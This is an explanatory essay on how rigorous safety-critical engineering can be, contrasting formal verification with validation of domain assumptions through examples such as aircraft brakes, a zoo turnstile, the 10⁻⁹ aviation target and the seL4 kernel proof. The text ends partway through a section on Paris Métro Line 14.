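# How rigorous the science of safety-critical systems needs to be, and how rigorous it can be

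## The question and the terms it uses

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. Examples include aircraft flight controls, railway signalling and the shutdown systems of nuclear reactors, and many such systems now run on software. Engineers can prove mathematically that a program matches its specification, but they have no comparable way to prove that the program will keep people safe, because safety also depends on weather, pilots, other traffic and anything else outside the machine.

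In an October 2000 discussion paper, *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications*, Chris Harper, a doctoral researcher at the University of the West of England, called this second problem the "natural science" of safety-critical systems and asked how rigorous it should be. Rigour here means how far explicit assumptions and checkable steps protect a claim from error. An experienced engineer's opinion has a little rigour, a planned test has more, statistical inference from many tests has more again, and a proof that a computer has checked line by line has the most.

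### The terms, applied to an aircraft's brakes

In a somewhat simplified airliner braking system, the *requirement* is that the aircraft stops before the end of the runway without veering off the side. A requirement states what should be true in the world when the system is in use. The brake computer can only read sensors and open valves, so engineers also write a *specification*, which states what the system itself must do at its boundary with the world. The specification might be to enable the brakes when the load sensors on both main landing-gear legs register weight. To conclude that a system meeting the specification will also meet the requirement, engineers need a *domain assumption*, a statement about how the environment behaves. Here, the assumption is that both legs carry weight soon after every touchdown. Whether they do depends on wind, lift and piloting, which the brake computer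 can't control.

*Formal verification* is mathematical proof that a design or program satisfies its specification. For the brakes, it would show that the program releases them in exactly the specified cases, for every possible sequence of sensor readings. *Validation* is checking that the requirements and specification are right for the real world. For the brakes, it would check whether weight on both legs is a good sign that braking is safe, and whether that sign comes early enough to leave room to stop.

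A team can do the verification perfectly and still get the validation wrong. In the survey *Critical System Properties*, Rushby (1993) noted that even the correct operation of a critical system can have serious consequences if its requirements are flawed. The slides *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* distinguish three cases: the software correctly implements its requirements, but the behaviour they describe is unsafe for the system as a whole; the requirements omit something needed for safety; or the software does things that nobody specified. Proof can rule out unspecified behaviour, but it cannot correct an unsafe requirement, and it reveals a missing one only if the omission causes a contradiction or an unhandled case in the specification.

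The word "failure" has more than one meaning. For Rushby, a failure is any departure from the service that people require of the system. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, uses a narrower definition. Its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines a failure as an occurrence after which a component no longer functions as intended, and adds that errors may cause failures but are not failures themselves. If the brake computer holds the brakes off, exactly as specified, and the aircraft runs off the end of the runway, no component has failed in the FAA's sense, but the system has failed in Rushby's.

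Engineers use two measures of how often a system fails. A *failure rate* is the expected number of failures per hour, for a system in continuous use such as flight control software. A *probability of failure on demand* is the chance that a system fails when called on, which suits equipment that acts only in emergencies, such as a reactor's shutdown system. Neither number exactly measures safety. Thomas (2017) points out in *Safety-Critical Systems* that a car that often fails to start is unreliable but safe while parked in the drive.

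Thomas, a software engineer who also took part in the debate that prompted Harper's paper, separates two sources of uncertainty behind such numbers. One is chance variation in the world, which engineers call *aleatoric uncertainty*. For example, wind, runway surface and landing speed differ from one flight to the next. The other is *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from lack of knowledge, such as not knowing whether some untried combination of sensor readings sets off a fault in the brake program. More study can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but it can't stop the wind from varying.

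Some engineers object that software has no failure probability, since a fault produces the same failure whenever the same circumstances recur. Thomas answers that the circumstances arise at random, so the failures do too. Because knowledge is incomplete, a claim about the brakes needs both a failure rate and a *confidence*, the probability that the claim is true given the evidence.

### The debate of October 2000

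Members of a University of York mailing list for specialists in safety-critical systems argued over "intelligent systems" between about 29 September and 2 October 2000. They used the term to cover expert systems, neural networks and self-driving cars. Ken Frith, who opened the thread, dreaded having to apply formal proofs to such systems and asked how anyone could give satisfactory assurance for a system that keeps changing itself as it learns. Peter Ladkin replied that nobody had a method for checking a system's "intelligence" that came close to verification in the formal-methods sense.

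Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher, described riding in a car at a demonstration of an American automated highway project, on a straight stretch of road closed to other traffic. The car suddenly turned left and the safety driver had to grab the wheel. He explained that a shadow, perhaps four inches wide, had confused the vision system. When the passengers asked about tunnels and overpasses, he said the team had not tackled that problem yet. Leveson sat on the committee that later recommended ending the programme.

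The list did not settle the matter. Nine years later, EE Journal's *Safety and Aristotle* (2009) described it as having many thoughtful members who still could not agree on "some pretty fundamental things".

Harper wrote his paper as a reply to the thread. He repeated other members' advice that developers under pressure to put artificial intelligence into a safety-critical product in 2000 should redesign the system without it. If the customer refused, the developers should use conventional components to isolate or interlock the intelligent part, so that its mistakes could not cause harm. If that was impossible, they should withdraw from the project. Harper's own proposals were for research prototypes, kept well away from the public, and for products ten or more years off.

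### Natural science and design science

Harper thinks the impasse arose because his colleagues trusted methods for answering a different question from the one Frith had asked. From formal methods, and the less mathematical "structured" methods that preceded them, developers learn how to define a system but get little help in deciding what system to define. He uses *design science* to mean the methods for describing a system and for turning a specification into an implementation without error. He uses *natural science* to mean theories that explain and predict how things behave in the real world, whatever technology the engineers go on to use. For most safety-critical systems, the natural science comes from physics and control theory; for artificial intelligence, researchers have tended to borrow it from psychology or biology. Harper invited readers to suggest better labels.

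The split has a logical basis. Every formal system starts from axioms that its users accept without proof, and in system design some of those axioms state what the system is supposed to do. The method therefore cannot prove that the required behaviour is safe, because it takes that behaviour as its starting point. Engineers who already know that a specification describes safe behaviour can turn it into code without introducing errors, but a proof that code matches its specification does not by itself show that the code behaves safely.

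Harper used a respected paper from the mailing list's own circle to show how the two sciences appear together in practice. *Requirements specification for process-control systems* (Leveson, Heimdahl and colleagues, 1994) presents a way of writing formal requirements and applies it to TCAS II, which warns airline pilots of a possible collision with another aircraft and tells them how to avoid it. One section models the problem as a control loop and discusses which aspects of collision avoidance the requirements should capture, which is natural science. The next section is design science. It describes a specification language built on statecharts (diagrams of a system's states and the transitions between them) and the properties its designers wanted, such as simplicity and consistency. Harper counted about 5 pages of natural science and about 20 of design science, and thought the ratio might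 reflect the priorities of the whole field.

He also rightly called the count "a crude metric". The journal printed the entire article on 24 pages, so he was probably counting pages in a differently formatted copy from Leveson's web site. More importantly, most of a paper that introduces a language will be about the language. Part of the aim was also to create a notation that aviation experts with no training in computer science could read and review, which helps with validation. The example makes the distinction clear, but it is weak evidence that the field had neglected one side of it.

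### The thesis and the worry against it

Harper thinks the success of formal proof has set "something of a false standard". A proof that an implementation matches its specification holds permanently for that version of the program, and certifiers rightly draw confidence from it. Researchers then expect the same kind of proof for claims about how systems behave in the world, find that they cannot get it, and conclude that intelligent systems cannot be assured.

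He replies that this degree of rigour is neither possible nor necessary for theories of behaviour. His argument that it is impossible follows Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that tests can refute a scientific theory but never finally establish it. A theory of how a robot or an aircraft behaves among gusts and obstacles remains a hypothesis, valid until some test contradicts it. To argue that such rigour is unnecessary, he points to airliners, whose designers still base flight control laws on Newton's mechanics although relativity is the more complete theory. This example favours his case, since physicists know very well where Newton's theory stops working.

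If proof is not the standard, another is needed, and Harper complained that nobody had agreed on one. He asked how many attempts at falsification a theory must survive, and how severe they must be, before engineers may build a safety-critical system on it. He distinguished this from estimating a failure rate. He accepted that statistics are necessary and hard to get, but the decision to treat a theory as dependable seemed to him qualitative. He left the answer open and suggested that the mailing list discuss it.

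People who certify systems have good reason to be wary of accepting "enough testing" in place of proof. A demand for proof is useful even where nobody can meet it, because it lets an engineer refuse the work. Ladkin read the British computing society's professional code as saying that an engineer need not accept a contract that asks for the impossible, and must tell the customer that it is impossible. If the standard is "enough testing", somebody has to judge what is enough, usually while a customer waits, and a mistake that lets an unsafe system through can kill people, which is worse than delaying a product. Thomas gives some support for this worry. Suppliers often argue that software is safe because it has already run without trouble elsewhere, and he finds that most such arguments fail the conditions that would make them valid, and that customers and regulators accept them far too often.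 This is one experienced engineer's judgement, not a measured rate, but a vague standard of evidence would invite such arguments.

Harper's advice to redesign, isolate or withdraw shows that he did not want a lower standard for the products of his day. The disagreement is over whether a different kind of standard, once developed, could be as hard to cheat. More than two decades later, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues take a middle position in *The Safety of Autonomy*. They hold that autonomy does not overturn existing safety processes, but that engineers must add new methods to them, above all where machine learning perceives and decides.

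### Where the figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from

Civil aviation regulators set a target probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or one in a billion, for the worst class of events, those that would normally destroy the aircraft. A single aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to accumulate a billion hours.

The FAA traces the number to the British certification of Concorde in the 1960s, and the European authorities set out the reasoning in the JAA's *System Design and Analysis*:

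- Historically there has been about one serious accident per million flight hours, a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour. (Harper, retelling the argument, makes it one fatal accident.)
- Problems with the aircraft's own systems account for about 10 percent of these. New designs should do no worse, so all system-related causes together get 10⁻⁷ per hour.
- Nobody can check that total until every system on the aircraft has been through numerical analysis. The authorities therefore suppose that there are about 100 "failure conditions" that could prevent a safe landing, and give each an equal share: 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

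The JAA acknowledges that the figure of 100 is arbitrary. Thomas quotes a second derivation of the same answer. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10⁷ hours. If each aircraft has 10 systems, each with 10 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and none of the 100 conditions is to occur in the life of the fleet, the probability of each must again be no more than about 10⁻⁹ per hour. But recent aircraft types have fleets of thousands. A fleet that flies 10⁸ hours would need 10⁻¹⁰ by the same calculation, so the two derivations agree partly because of the inputs chosen.

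Regulators do not treat the number as a summary of safety. The FAA says it is not a target for the accident rate, and that meeting it is not enough if experience indicates that the failure condition can occur. As a general rule, no single failure may lead to catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. The JAA says its method does not apply directly to software, because it is not feasible to assess the number or kinds of errors that remain in a finished program. Separate standards govern how developers produce and check software. Nuclear regulators are warier of very small numbers. Their common position, which Thomas quotes, is to treat with extreme caution any claim below 10⁻⁴ per demand or per year for a single software-based system.

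Harper objects to the 10 percent figure. The derivation sets aside the other 90 percent of accidents, which come from human error, severe weather and similar causes. That makes sense only if a human pilot handles all the aircraft's interactions with its surroundings and the systems merely pass on commands. This was roughly true when the argument came into use, but once a computer decides when to brake or climb, the system can make some of the mistakes that pilots used to make.

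In its 2024 guidance, the FAA does not consider it feasible to put a probability on crew error, and it lets analysts assume that the crew will respond correctly to a failure if the warning is recognisable and the workload reasonable. Analysts may include the probability of weather conditions, such as 3 in 1,000 flights for a tailwind above 10 knots at takeoff or landing, but only as circumstances that make a failure or error dangerous. The calculation leaves out landings in which the aircraft runs off the runway even though every component works and nobody has made an error.

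By the derivation's own arithmetic, a system that took over the pilot's whole share of accidents would have a larger allowance, 10⁻⁶ per hour instead of 10⁻⁷, so the objection does not simply call for a stricter number. But that allowance would have to cover gusts, wrong wind reports and other events that nobody can list in advance as a hundred failure conditions. Harper thought it an open question whether anyone could ever claim 10⁻⁹ for the autonomous behaviour of such a system, because the environment can push it into danger even when it has chosen reasonably. He believed this had happened to an Airbus that overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993.

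## Whether claims about the world can be proved

Harper rests his case on a philosophical claim: nobody can prove how a system will behave among gusts, obstacles and people. Two researchers in software requirements had already found a notation precise enough to test it. Zave recalls that she and Michael Jackson felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood basic matters such as control, that is, whether the machine or its surroundings bring an event about. Their 1997 paper, "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering", puts the result in one line:

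K, S ⊢ R

K stands for the domain assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirement. The sign ⊢ means that what is on its right follows logically from what is on its left. If the entailment holds and the system meets S, then R is true wherever K is true. For the airliner's brakes, K includes the assumption that both landing-gear legs carry weight soon after touchdown.

### The turnstile at the zoo

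*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) gives a complete worked example, using the letter E for what Jackson and Zave later called K. A zoo has a coin-operated turnstile and needs a program to control its lock. A visitor pushes the barrier to an intermediate position, from which it turns by itself and moves the visitor into the zoo. The computer registers every coin and push and sends the signals that lock and unlock the barrier, but it receives no signal when somebody enters.

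The zoo has two requirements. Entries must never outnumber coins, and the machine must not keep out anyone who has paid. Neither will do as a specification, because both mention entries, which the computer cannot detect. A specification may constrain only what the machine itself controls, and the machine must be able to work out from past events what to do next. The computer can't make visitors pay, so it has to use the lock to prevent unpaid pushes. To do that reliably it needs some facts about the turnstile, and these make up K:

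- Pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push.
- As long as unlock and lock signals alternate, starting with an unlock, nobody can push the barrier while it is locked.
- Hydraulic damping keeps at least 750 milliseconds between a push and the entry that follows, and at least 10 milliseconds pass between that entry and the next push.

The specification S then has five clauses:

- The machine sends unlock and lock signals alternately, starting with an unlock.
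- If the barrier is locked and pushes equal coins, the machine does not unlock it.
- If the barrier is unlocked and coins outnumber pushes, the machine does not lock it.
- If the barrier is locked and coins outnumber pushes, the machine unlocks it within 250 milliseconds.
- If the barrier is unlocked and pushes equal coins, the machine locks it within 760 milliseconds.

The last figure is 750 + 10, the shortest possible time between two pushes. The machine may spend most of that time waiting for another coin, which would make locking unnecessary and keep the queue moving.

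The first requirement now follows by contradiction. Suppose a push makes pushes outnumber coins for the first time. Just before it, the two counts were equal and the barrier was unlocked, since nobody can push a locked barrier. The machine never unlocks the barrier without a coin in credit, so the previous push must have made the counts equal while the barrier was unlocked. The machine then locks the barrier within 760 milliseconds, and no push can follow another that quickly, so the supposed push cannot happen. Pushes therefore never outnumber coins, and neither do entries, since each entry needs its own push.

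Jackson and Zave call their derivation too informal to be a proof, mainly because they skip some subtleties in the second requirement. They also ignore the time signals take to travel along the wire. If that delay mattered, they would treat the wire as part of the environment and write assumptions about it too.

### A false assumption and a valid proof

Suppose the damper has started to leak, so the barrier swings round in 300 milliseconds instead of 750. The other assumptions still hold.

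| Time (ms) | Event | Coins | Pushes | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First visitor pays | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | Machine unlocks the barrier | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | First visitor pushes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,300 | First visitor enters | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,310 | Second visitor pushes without paying | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1,610 | Second visitor enters | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Two people are in the zoo for one coin, so the requirement has failed. But the machine met its specification. It unlocked in time, and it still had 450 milliseconds left to lock when the second visitor pushed. The proof is also correct, but it applies only when K and S are both true, and here K is false.

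If K is false, more than one visitor could get in free. The specification requires the machine to lock the barrier when pushes *equal* coins. After the second push, pushes exceed coins, and no clause covers that state because it could never arise if K were true. A program could therefore leave the barrier open to the whole queue and still meet its specification. "Equal or exceed" would have been safer wording, but only someone who had imagined K being false would have had a reason to choose it.

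In this run, the computer's counts reveal the problem. But if the damper worked and a parent squeezed through with a child on one push, the log would show one coin and one push, just as it would for a single visitor. The computer cannot detect entries, so someone would have to count visitors at the gate to expose the false assumption that each push lets in only one person.

### The dispute over program proofs

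Anyone can check the turnstile argument in a few minutes. Proofs about real programs are far longer, and De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that nobody would ever have good reason to believe them. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem only after colleagues have listened to the proof, refereed it, put it in their own words, generalised it and used it elsewhere. Even then, mistakes can last. Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. The paper argued that program verifications get no such scrutiny because they are too long and tedious for anyone to read or pass on, so a customer can only take them on faith or ignore them.

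One of their examples is more relevant to Harper's question than to theirs. They say that people trust the classical equations for stress in structures because of seeing bridges stand. Standing bridges are evidence about steel and loads, and a more careful derivation of the equations could not replace that evidence.

Readers' letters appeared that November in the same magazine, *Communications of the ACM*. Nearly all of the writers in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (Pomerantz, Glazer and others, 1979) were delighted with the paper, but Leslie Lamport was not. He replied that a theorem either follows from its axioms or does not, which a "general election" cannot settle. He compared programmers who only tested to geometers before Euclid, who could only try a theorem on a few diagrams. In a later comment on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), Lamport wrote that the paper had compared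 sensible engineering that used no verification with a version of verification that only naive enthusiasts believed in, though he admitted that there had been quite a few of them.

*Social processes, program verification and all that* (Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan, 2009) accepts that proof is a social activity but denies that formal verification is at odds with it. By then researchers had made great progress with interactive theorem provers, programs that check each step of a proof while a person guides it. This answers much of the 1979 complaint, because colleagues don't need to read every step if a checker they trust has gone through them. They do need to read the theorem and ask whether its K, S and R are the right ones, which a few people can do in an afternoon if the statement is short.

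Two of the 1979 letters raise an objection that better proof tools would not answer. Richard Hill, who had spent ten years on statistical software, distinguished bugs in a program from errors in its specification. He wrote that neither proof nor testing catches specification errors, because the program does what was specified. He added that users always find these errors very quickly, though repairs are often extremely expensive. That is tolerable for statistics packages, but users of a safety-critical system may discover the error through an accident. Joshua Turner, at an insurance company, observed that a verifier needs a machine-readable specification, so it can only compare one encoding with another and cannot show that either matches what the customer wanted.

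Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher of computing, developed the point in "The Limits of Correctness" (1985). He opened with an incident in October 1960, when the rising moon caused an American early-warning radar in Greenland to report a massive Soviet missile attack. Smith explained that designers build every program on a model of the world that leaves out nearly everything, but the program acts in the world itself. Logicians have a good mathematical theory of how programs relate to models, but there is no comparable theory of how models relate to the world. A "proof of correctness" therefore shows only that two descriptions agree.

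In Zave and Jackson's scheme, the model is part of K. The radar's designers assumed something like "nothing but an aircraft or a missile returns a strong echo from over there". Had they written that down, a colleague might have thought of the moon. But if nobody on the project thinks of the moon, no logical check will reveal the omission. Ladkin makes the same point in *The Use of Formal Methods* with the example of a stable door. He wants engineers to check that their requirements rule out every danger they can express in their chosen language, such as shutting the door on a bolting horse. But the language may have no word for grease, and if the grease on the hinges gives off poison, the engineers will have to discover that later.

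James Fetzer, a philosopher of science, applied the same doubt to computer programs. In "Program Verification: The Very Idea" (1988), he distinguished the program as an abstract object, about which people can prove theorems, from the program as a cause of what a physical machine does. He argued that only observation can show that the machine's behavior matches the abstract program, so verification can never guarantee what a running program will do. In March 1989, ten researchers, including Leveson, wrote to the magazine that had published the paper to say that he had misrepresented the aims of their field.

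Fetzer's distinction is sound, so Harper conceded slightly too much to formal proof. To derive the specification S from a program P, engineers need an assumption M about the processor and the compiler: M, P ⊢ S. Like K, M is a claim about the physical world. The permanence Harper attributes to proofs of implementation applies to the program text, not to the computer in the aircraft. M and K still differ greatly in practice. Manufacturers design processors to make M true and can test many identical copies, whereas K concerns things nobody designs, such as the wind or the visitors to a zoo.

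Formal-methods researchers can reply that a conditional proof is useful because it makes its conditions explicit. Many specifications of the period assumed that a machine always reacts before the next event arrives. With that assumption, the turnstile's damper would never have come up. Jackson and Zave did not assume this, so they had to investigate how quickly one push could follow another, and they recorded the answer as a number in K. A maintenance engineer who reads it knows what to measure. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* treats questioning assumptions as part of deriving a specification from requirements, along with arguing that the specification satisfies those requirements.

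This answer is convincing but incomplete. A proof makes explicit only the assumptions its writers could put into words. It is also worthless if the assumptions contradict one another, because every requirement follows from a contradiction, including the one people want. Engineers can use logic to look for contradictions, but they have to observe the world to find out whether a consistent set of assumptions is true.

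### Popper and the question about tomorrow

Jackson and Zave note which of their statements an observation could refute. Two pushes in a row with no entry between them would refute the first assumption about the turnstile. No observation could refute their definition of the locked state, because it only fixes the meaning of a term. Their distinction is close to Popper's test for whether a theory is empirical, which is all Harper needs from Popper to argue that proof is impossible.

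But Harper also needs an account of when an engineer may rely on a theory, and Popper helps much less with that. Popper called a theory "corroborated" when it has survived severe tests, meaning tests it would probably have failed if it were false. He insisted that corroboration describes a theory's past performance and does not make the theory probable. Jan van den Bos, another of the 1979 correspondents, applied the idea to software, counting a program as corroborated as long as its results agree with its specification. Following Popper fully, he thought it safest to assign any program, like any other empirical theory, a zero probability of being correct. He added that people may have faith or confidence in a program, but that those terms have no place in the theory of knowledge.

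An engineer who signs a certificate is predicting how a system will behave, and a record of past tests may not justify that prediction. The philosopher Wesley Salmon stated this problem most fully in "Rational Prediction" (1981). People use theories to decide what to do as well as to explain things, and a decision depends on what will happen next. If corroboration only describes past tests, it gives no reason to expect the theory to hold tomorrow. If it does give such a reason, it relies on induction from the past to the future, which Popper said science could do without.

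Suppose that an engineer times the turnstile's damper on 10,000 pushes between May and September and never records less than 750 milliseconds. The theory "the delay is always at least 750 milliseconds" has survived every test. So has the theory "the delay is at least 750 milliseconds until the first hard frost, and 300 after that". On Popper's advice, the engineer should test the damper where the two predictions differ, by cooling it to −10 °C. Harper means this when he asks how severe the tests should be. The advice is excellent, but it works only for rival theories that somebody has thought of and can test in advance. No test before opening day can distinguish "the delay is always at least 750 milliseconds" from "the delay is at least 750 milliseconds until opening day". The engineer reasonably dismisses the second theory because oil and seals don't respond to dates. But this is background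 knowledge about how materials behave, and the engineer trusts it to hold tomorrow because it has held before.

Popper replied that nobody can guarantee any theory, but people have to act, and it is rational to act on the best-tested theory available. Salmon asked why that choice is rational if past tests carry no information about the future. A further difficulty for safety engineering is that Popper's rule only ranks theories against each other. That helps someone who must choose one of them, but a certifier can refuse them all, as Harper advised for the products of 2000. The best-tested theory of how a robot behaves in a crowd may still be far too weak to justify putting the robot in one. Ranking theories cannot settle how much testing is enough, which was Harper's question.

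This does less harm to Harper's main argument than to his choice of philosopher, because proof cannot establish K whether or not induction is legitimate. But when he asks whether a theory is "dependable", he is asking about the future, and that requires some form of inductive inference. Statistical inference from tests is the most developed form, and it assumes that the conditions of use will resemble the conditions of the test. McDermid (2014), in *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*, reaches a similar position without the philosophy. He separates doubt about the implementation from doubt about the requirements, which comes from limited understanding of the physics and the surroundings. For instance, engineers may not know how weather or volcanic particles affect what a radar can detect. He writes that only testing validates our understanding of the real world, which for him includes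 the human operators.

### What Newton's mechanics has that most theories of behaviour lack

Harper's second argument was that proof is unnecessary, since airliners fly safely on Newton's mechanics. A false theory can be good enough, but this example works only because anyone can calculate how large the theory's error is. Newton gives the momentum of a body as mv. Relativity gives mv/√(1 − v²/c²), where c is the speed of light. At low speeds the fractional difference is about v²/2c², which is roughly 3.5 × 10⁻¹³ for an airliner at 250 metres per second. Miscounting the passengers by one on an 80-tonne aircraft causes an error in the calculated momentum about three billion times as large.

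Physicists also know when Newton's laws are not accurate enough. Clocks on navigation satellites run about 38 millionths of a second a day faster than clocks on the ground, the net effect of their speed and the weaker gravity at their height. Uncorrected, this would cause position errors of about ten kilometres within a day. An airliner can therefore be steered using Newton's laws while its satellite navigation corrects for relativity. Its designers can tell when the correction is needed because the formula for it depends on quantities they know, such as speed and height.

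Newton's laws are also the best-supported part of what a flight control designer assumes. Designers also need figures for lift, drag, wing bending and gusts to predict how an aircraft will respond. These figures come from wind tunnels, flight tests and weather records, and their errors are far larger than 10⁻¹³. Designers can still use them because they have measured many of the errors and leave margins for them. Measured limits on error therefore support Harper's "useful though false" as much as the prestige of physics does.

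An approximate theory is safe to use when engineers know its error and its range, and the system can detect when it is leaving that range. Newton's mechanics meets these conditions for an airliner, but theories of behaviour in an open environment, where nobody can list every event in advance, seldom do. The automated car that Leveson rode in relied on some theory of what a road looks like to a camera, and that theory failed when the camera saw a narrow shadow. The team could not have written a formula relating the theory's error to the width of shadows, because nobody had known that shadows mattered. The car also had no instrument to detect that the scene was outside the range in which the theory worked.

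Harper was right that engineers need not wait for a perfect theory. But he did not spell out that a theory of intelligent behaviour, even one that has passed its tests, is not comparable to Newton's mechanics unless we know where it will start to fail.

### What remains for evidence

Writing a stronger specification almost never removes the need for K. The zoo's requirement is about entries, which the specification does not mention. The requirement could follow from the specification alone only if it held however visitors entered, and then the zoo would not need a turnstile. An engineer therefore needs a statement that connects pushes with entries, and that statement is about the barrier and the people who use it.

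A stronger specification can allow weaker assumptions in K. If the machine had to lock the barrier within 50 milliseconds of the last paid push, the leaking damper would have done no harm, because 300 milliseconds would still have been enough. But the turnstile would lock and unlock more often, and the queue would move more slowly. Engineers can often accept worse performance like this so that safety depends on assumptions that are easier to keep true.

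The engineers can also try to prove K from something deeper, for instance by deriving the damper's delay from the viscosity of the oil and the size of the valve. This is useful because it shows that cold weather and worn seals matter. But the derivation relies on premises about this particular oil and valve, which someone must have measured. Any deeper derivation would also start from observations. Harper's argument is right on this point, and better proof tools could not change that.

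How many observations K needs, and how severe the tests must be, depend on the consequences of K being false and on what each kind of evidence can detect. If K is false at the zoo, the owners lose the price of a ticket, whereas people may die if it is false for an airliner's brakes. The entailment K, S ⊢ R has the same form in both cases, so it cannot determine how much evidence is enough.

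## Formal proofs of software: cost and remaining faults

Proof can remove most of the doubt about whether a program meets its specification, but it cannot establish how the world behaves. The most rigorous kind is a machine-checked proof, in which a program checks every step. Since De Millo, Lipton and Perlis dismissed proofs of real programs in 1979, researchers and engineers have proved that an operating-system kernel, most of a compiler and the safety-critical software of a driverless metro line meet their specifications. Some of them published what the work cost, and other researchers have searched proved software for remaining faults.

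### How a proof links a program to its specification

The checker needs the specification and the program in the same logical language, so somebody must first define in that language what each program instruction does. The proof then shows that the specification allows every behaviour of the program, a relation computer scientists call *refinement*.

A program may run forever, so nobody can go through its behaviours one by one. The proof covers one kind of event at a time instead. For the zoo's turnstile, the specification refers to two counts, coins (c) and pushes (p). Suppose the programmer stores only the visitors' unused credit, n, in a single byte, which holds whole numbers from 0 to 255. Leaving the timing aside, the proof has to show that n = c − p holds at the start and that every event preserves it:

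- At the start all three numbers are 0, so the relation holds.
- A coin raises c by 1, and the program adds 1 to n. If n = c − p before, then n + 1 = (c + 1) − p after.
- A push raises p by 1, and the program subtracts 1 from n. If n = c − p before, then n − 1 = c − (p + 1) after.

This would be fine for ordinary numbers, but the checker will reject the step for coins. If the byte holds 255 and another coin arrives, it goes back to 0, and the machine locks out 256 people who have paid. A tester would have to insert 256 coins without a push to see this happen. A larger counter would still have a limit, so the team must either assume that credit never reaches it or extend the specification to cover that case.

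Subtraction has a similar problem, because subtracting 1 from a byte that holds 0 gives 255. Here the checker will accept the subtraction if the proof may use the assumptions about the turnstile, which imply that nobody pushes when the credit is 0. If the damper leaks and somebody does push, the barrier stays open and up to 255 more people can walk in free.

A proof's *trusted computing base* is everything the proof relies on but does not establish. This normally includes the specification, the formal definition of the programming language, the compiler, the processor, any unproved code and the proof checker. The core of the checker is usually the least worrying part. For example, Isabelle, a widely used proof tool, can export its proofs for a small, separate program to recheck.

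### seL4: 20 person-years of proof for 8,700 lines

An operating system's kernel has unrestricted access to the hardware, so one fault in it can undermine every other program on the machine. seL4 is a *microkernel*, meaning that it provides only basic mechanisms such as memory management, message passing and access control, while device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. It has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) presented what they believed to be the first proof that a complete, general-purpose kernel does exactly what its specification allows.

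They described the kernel at three levels of detail. The way it chooses which thread (a running task) gets the processor next shows how the levels differ:

| Description | Size | Choosing the next thread |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines in Isabelle | Pick any thread that is ready to run, or stay idle |
| Executable specification, translated from a prototype | 13,000 lines in Isabelle | Search the queues from highest priority to lowest |
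| C program | 8,700 lines of C (15,000 in Isabelle) | The same search, with arrays and pointers in memory |

The team proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C program refines the executable one, so the C program also refines the abstract specification. Including libraries, the proof is 200,000 lines long.

Most of the work went into *invariants*, statements that must be true before and after every kernel operation. A simple example is that only the idle thread is ever in the idle state. The team had to prove that every operation preserved more than 150 invariants, many of them about which parts of memory may refer to which others. Invariants took 80 percent of the effort in the first of the two refinement proofs.

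The result holds whatever the programs running on the kernel do, even if they are malicious, because the model lets them change anything they have access to. It shows, as no realistic amount of testing could, that if the assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, gets stuck in an endless loop while serving a call, or follows a null pointer.

The design, prototype and C code of seL4 took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 9 went into tools and libraries that other projects could use and 11 into the proof of seL4 itself. Trustworthy Systems counts 7,500 lines of C as verified, so those 11 person-years covered about three lines per person per working day. Klein and colleagues forecast that a team doing the same for a new kernel would need 8 person-years in total, about twice what a standard estimation model predicts for ordinary development. They also cited an industry rule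 of thumb that a high level of security certification costs $10,000 per line. At that rate, certifying seL4 would have cost $87 million and given much weaker assurance than the proof.

The team got good value for its money even before it finished the proof. By the time the second refinement proof began, student projects and a port to another type of processor had revealed 16 defects in the C code. The proof revealed another 144. Most were typing mistakes or misreadings of the specification, though many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. On the ARM processor, for instance, the interrupt controller returns 0xFF when no interrupt is active, but in one place the code checked for a null value. These counts show that many simple faults can survive in code that people already use, but they don't measure how proof compares with testing, because nobody had thoroughly tested the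 C code first.

A change to a proved program can take more work to prove than its size suggests. A new call that combined several existing ones took a day to design and write, and less than a week to prove. Another feature, a single-use permission to reply to a message, changed less than 5 percent of the code but broke invariants throughout the kernel. Proving the kernel again took about one person-year, or 17 percent of the original proof effort.

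In 2009 the team assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware, the handling of memory caches and 1,200 lines of start-up code were correct. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues later added a proof that the binary code, which the processor runs, correctly implements the C program. They no longer had to trust the compiler, because a compiler error would make this proof fail. They also proved that the kernel enforces its access-control rules. Not every version of seL4 has all of these proofs.

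According to the seL4 project, nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since 2009, despite continued testing and use. In the same period, people found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including the start-up code, and in the assumptions about the compiler and the hardware. The project has an interest in the claim about verified code, but a single counterexample from a user would refute it. The developers still run hundreds of tests on every code change. Some cover the unverified parts, and others check whether the specified behaviour is what the developers intended.

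The specification covers only memory, messages and permissions. If a medical pump's dosing program runs on the kernel and calculates ten times the right dose, the kernel will deliver that command and still meet its specification.

### Paris Métro Line 14: proof on an industrial budget

Line 14 opened in October 1998 and has no drivers. Software controls when its trains move and stop, and when the train and platform doors open. The operator, RATP, had already tried formal methods on SACEM, an earlier train control system, whose engineers wrote a formal description of existing code. According to RATP slides published by Atelier B (2001), this work found about 20 errors in design or coding, and SACEM entered service a year late. Bonvoisin (2017), in *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP*, describes them as about 20 unsafe scenarios, which engineers corrected before the first passengers travelled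 in 1989.

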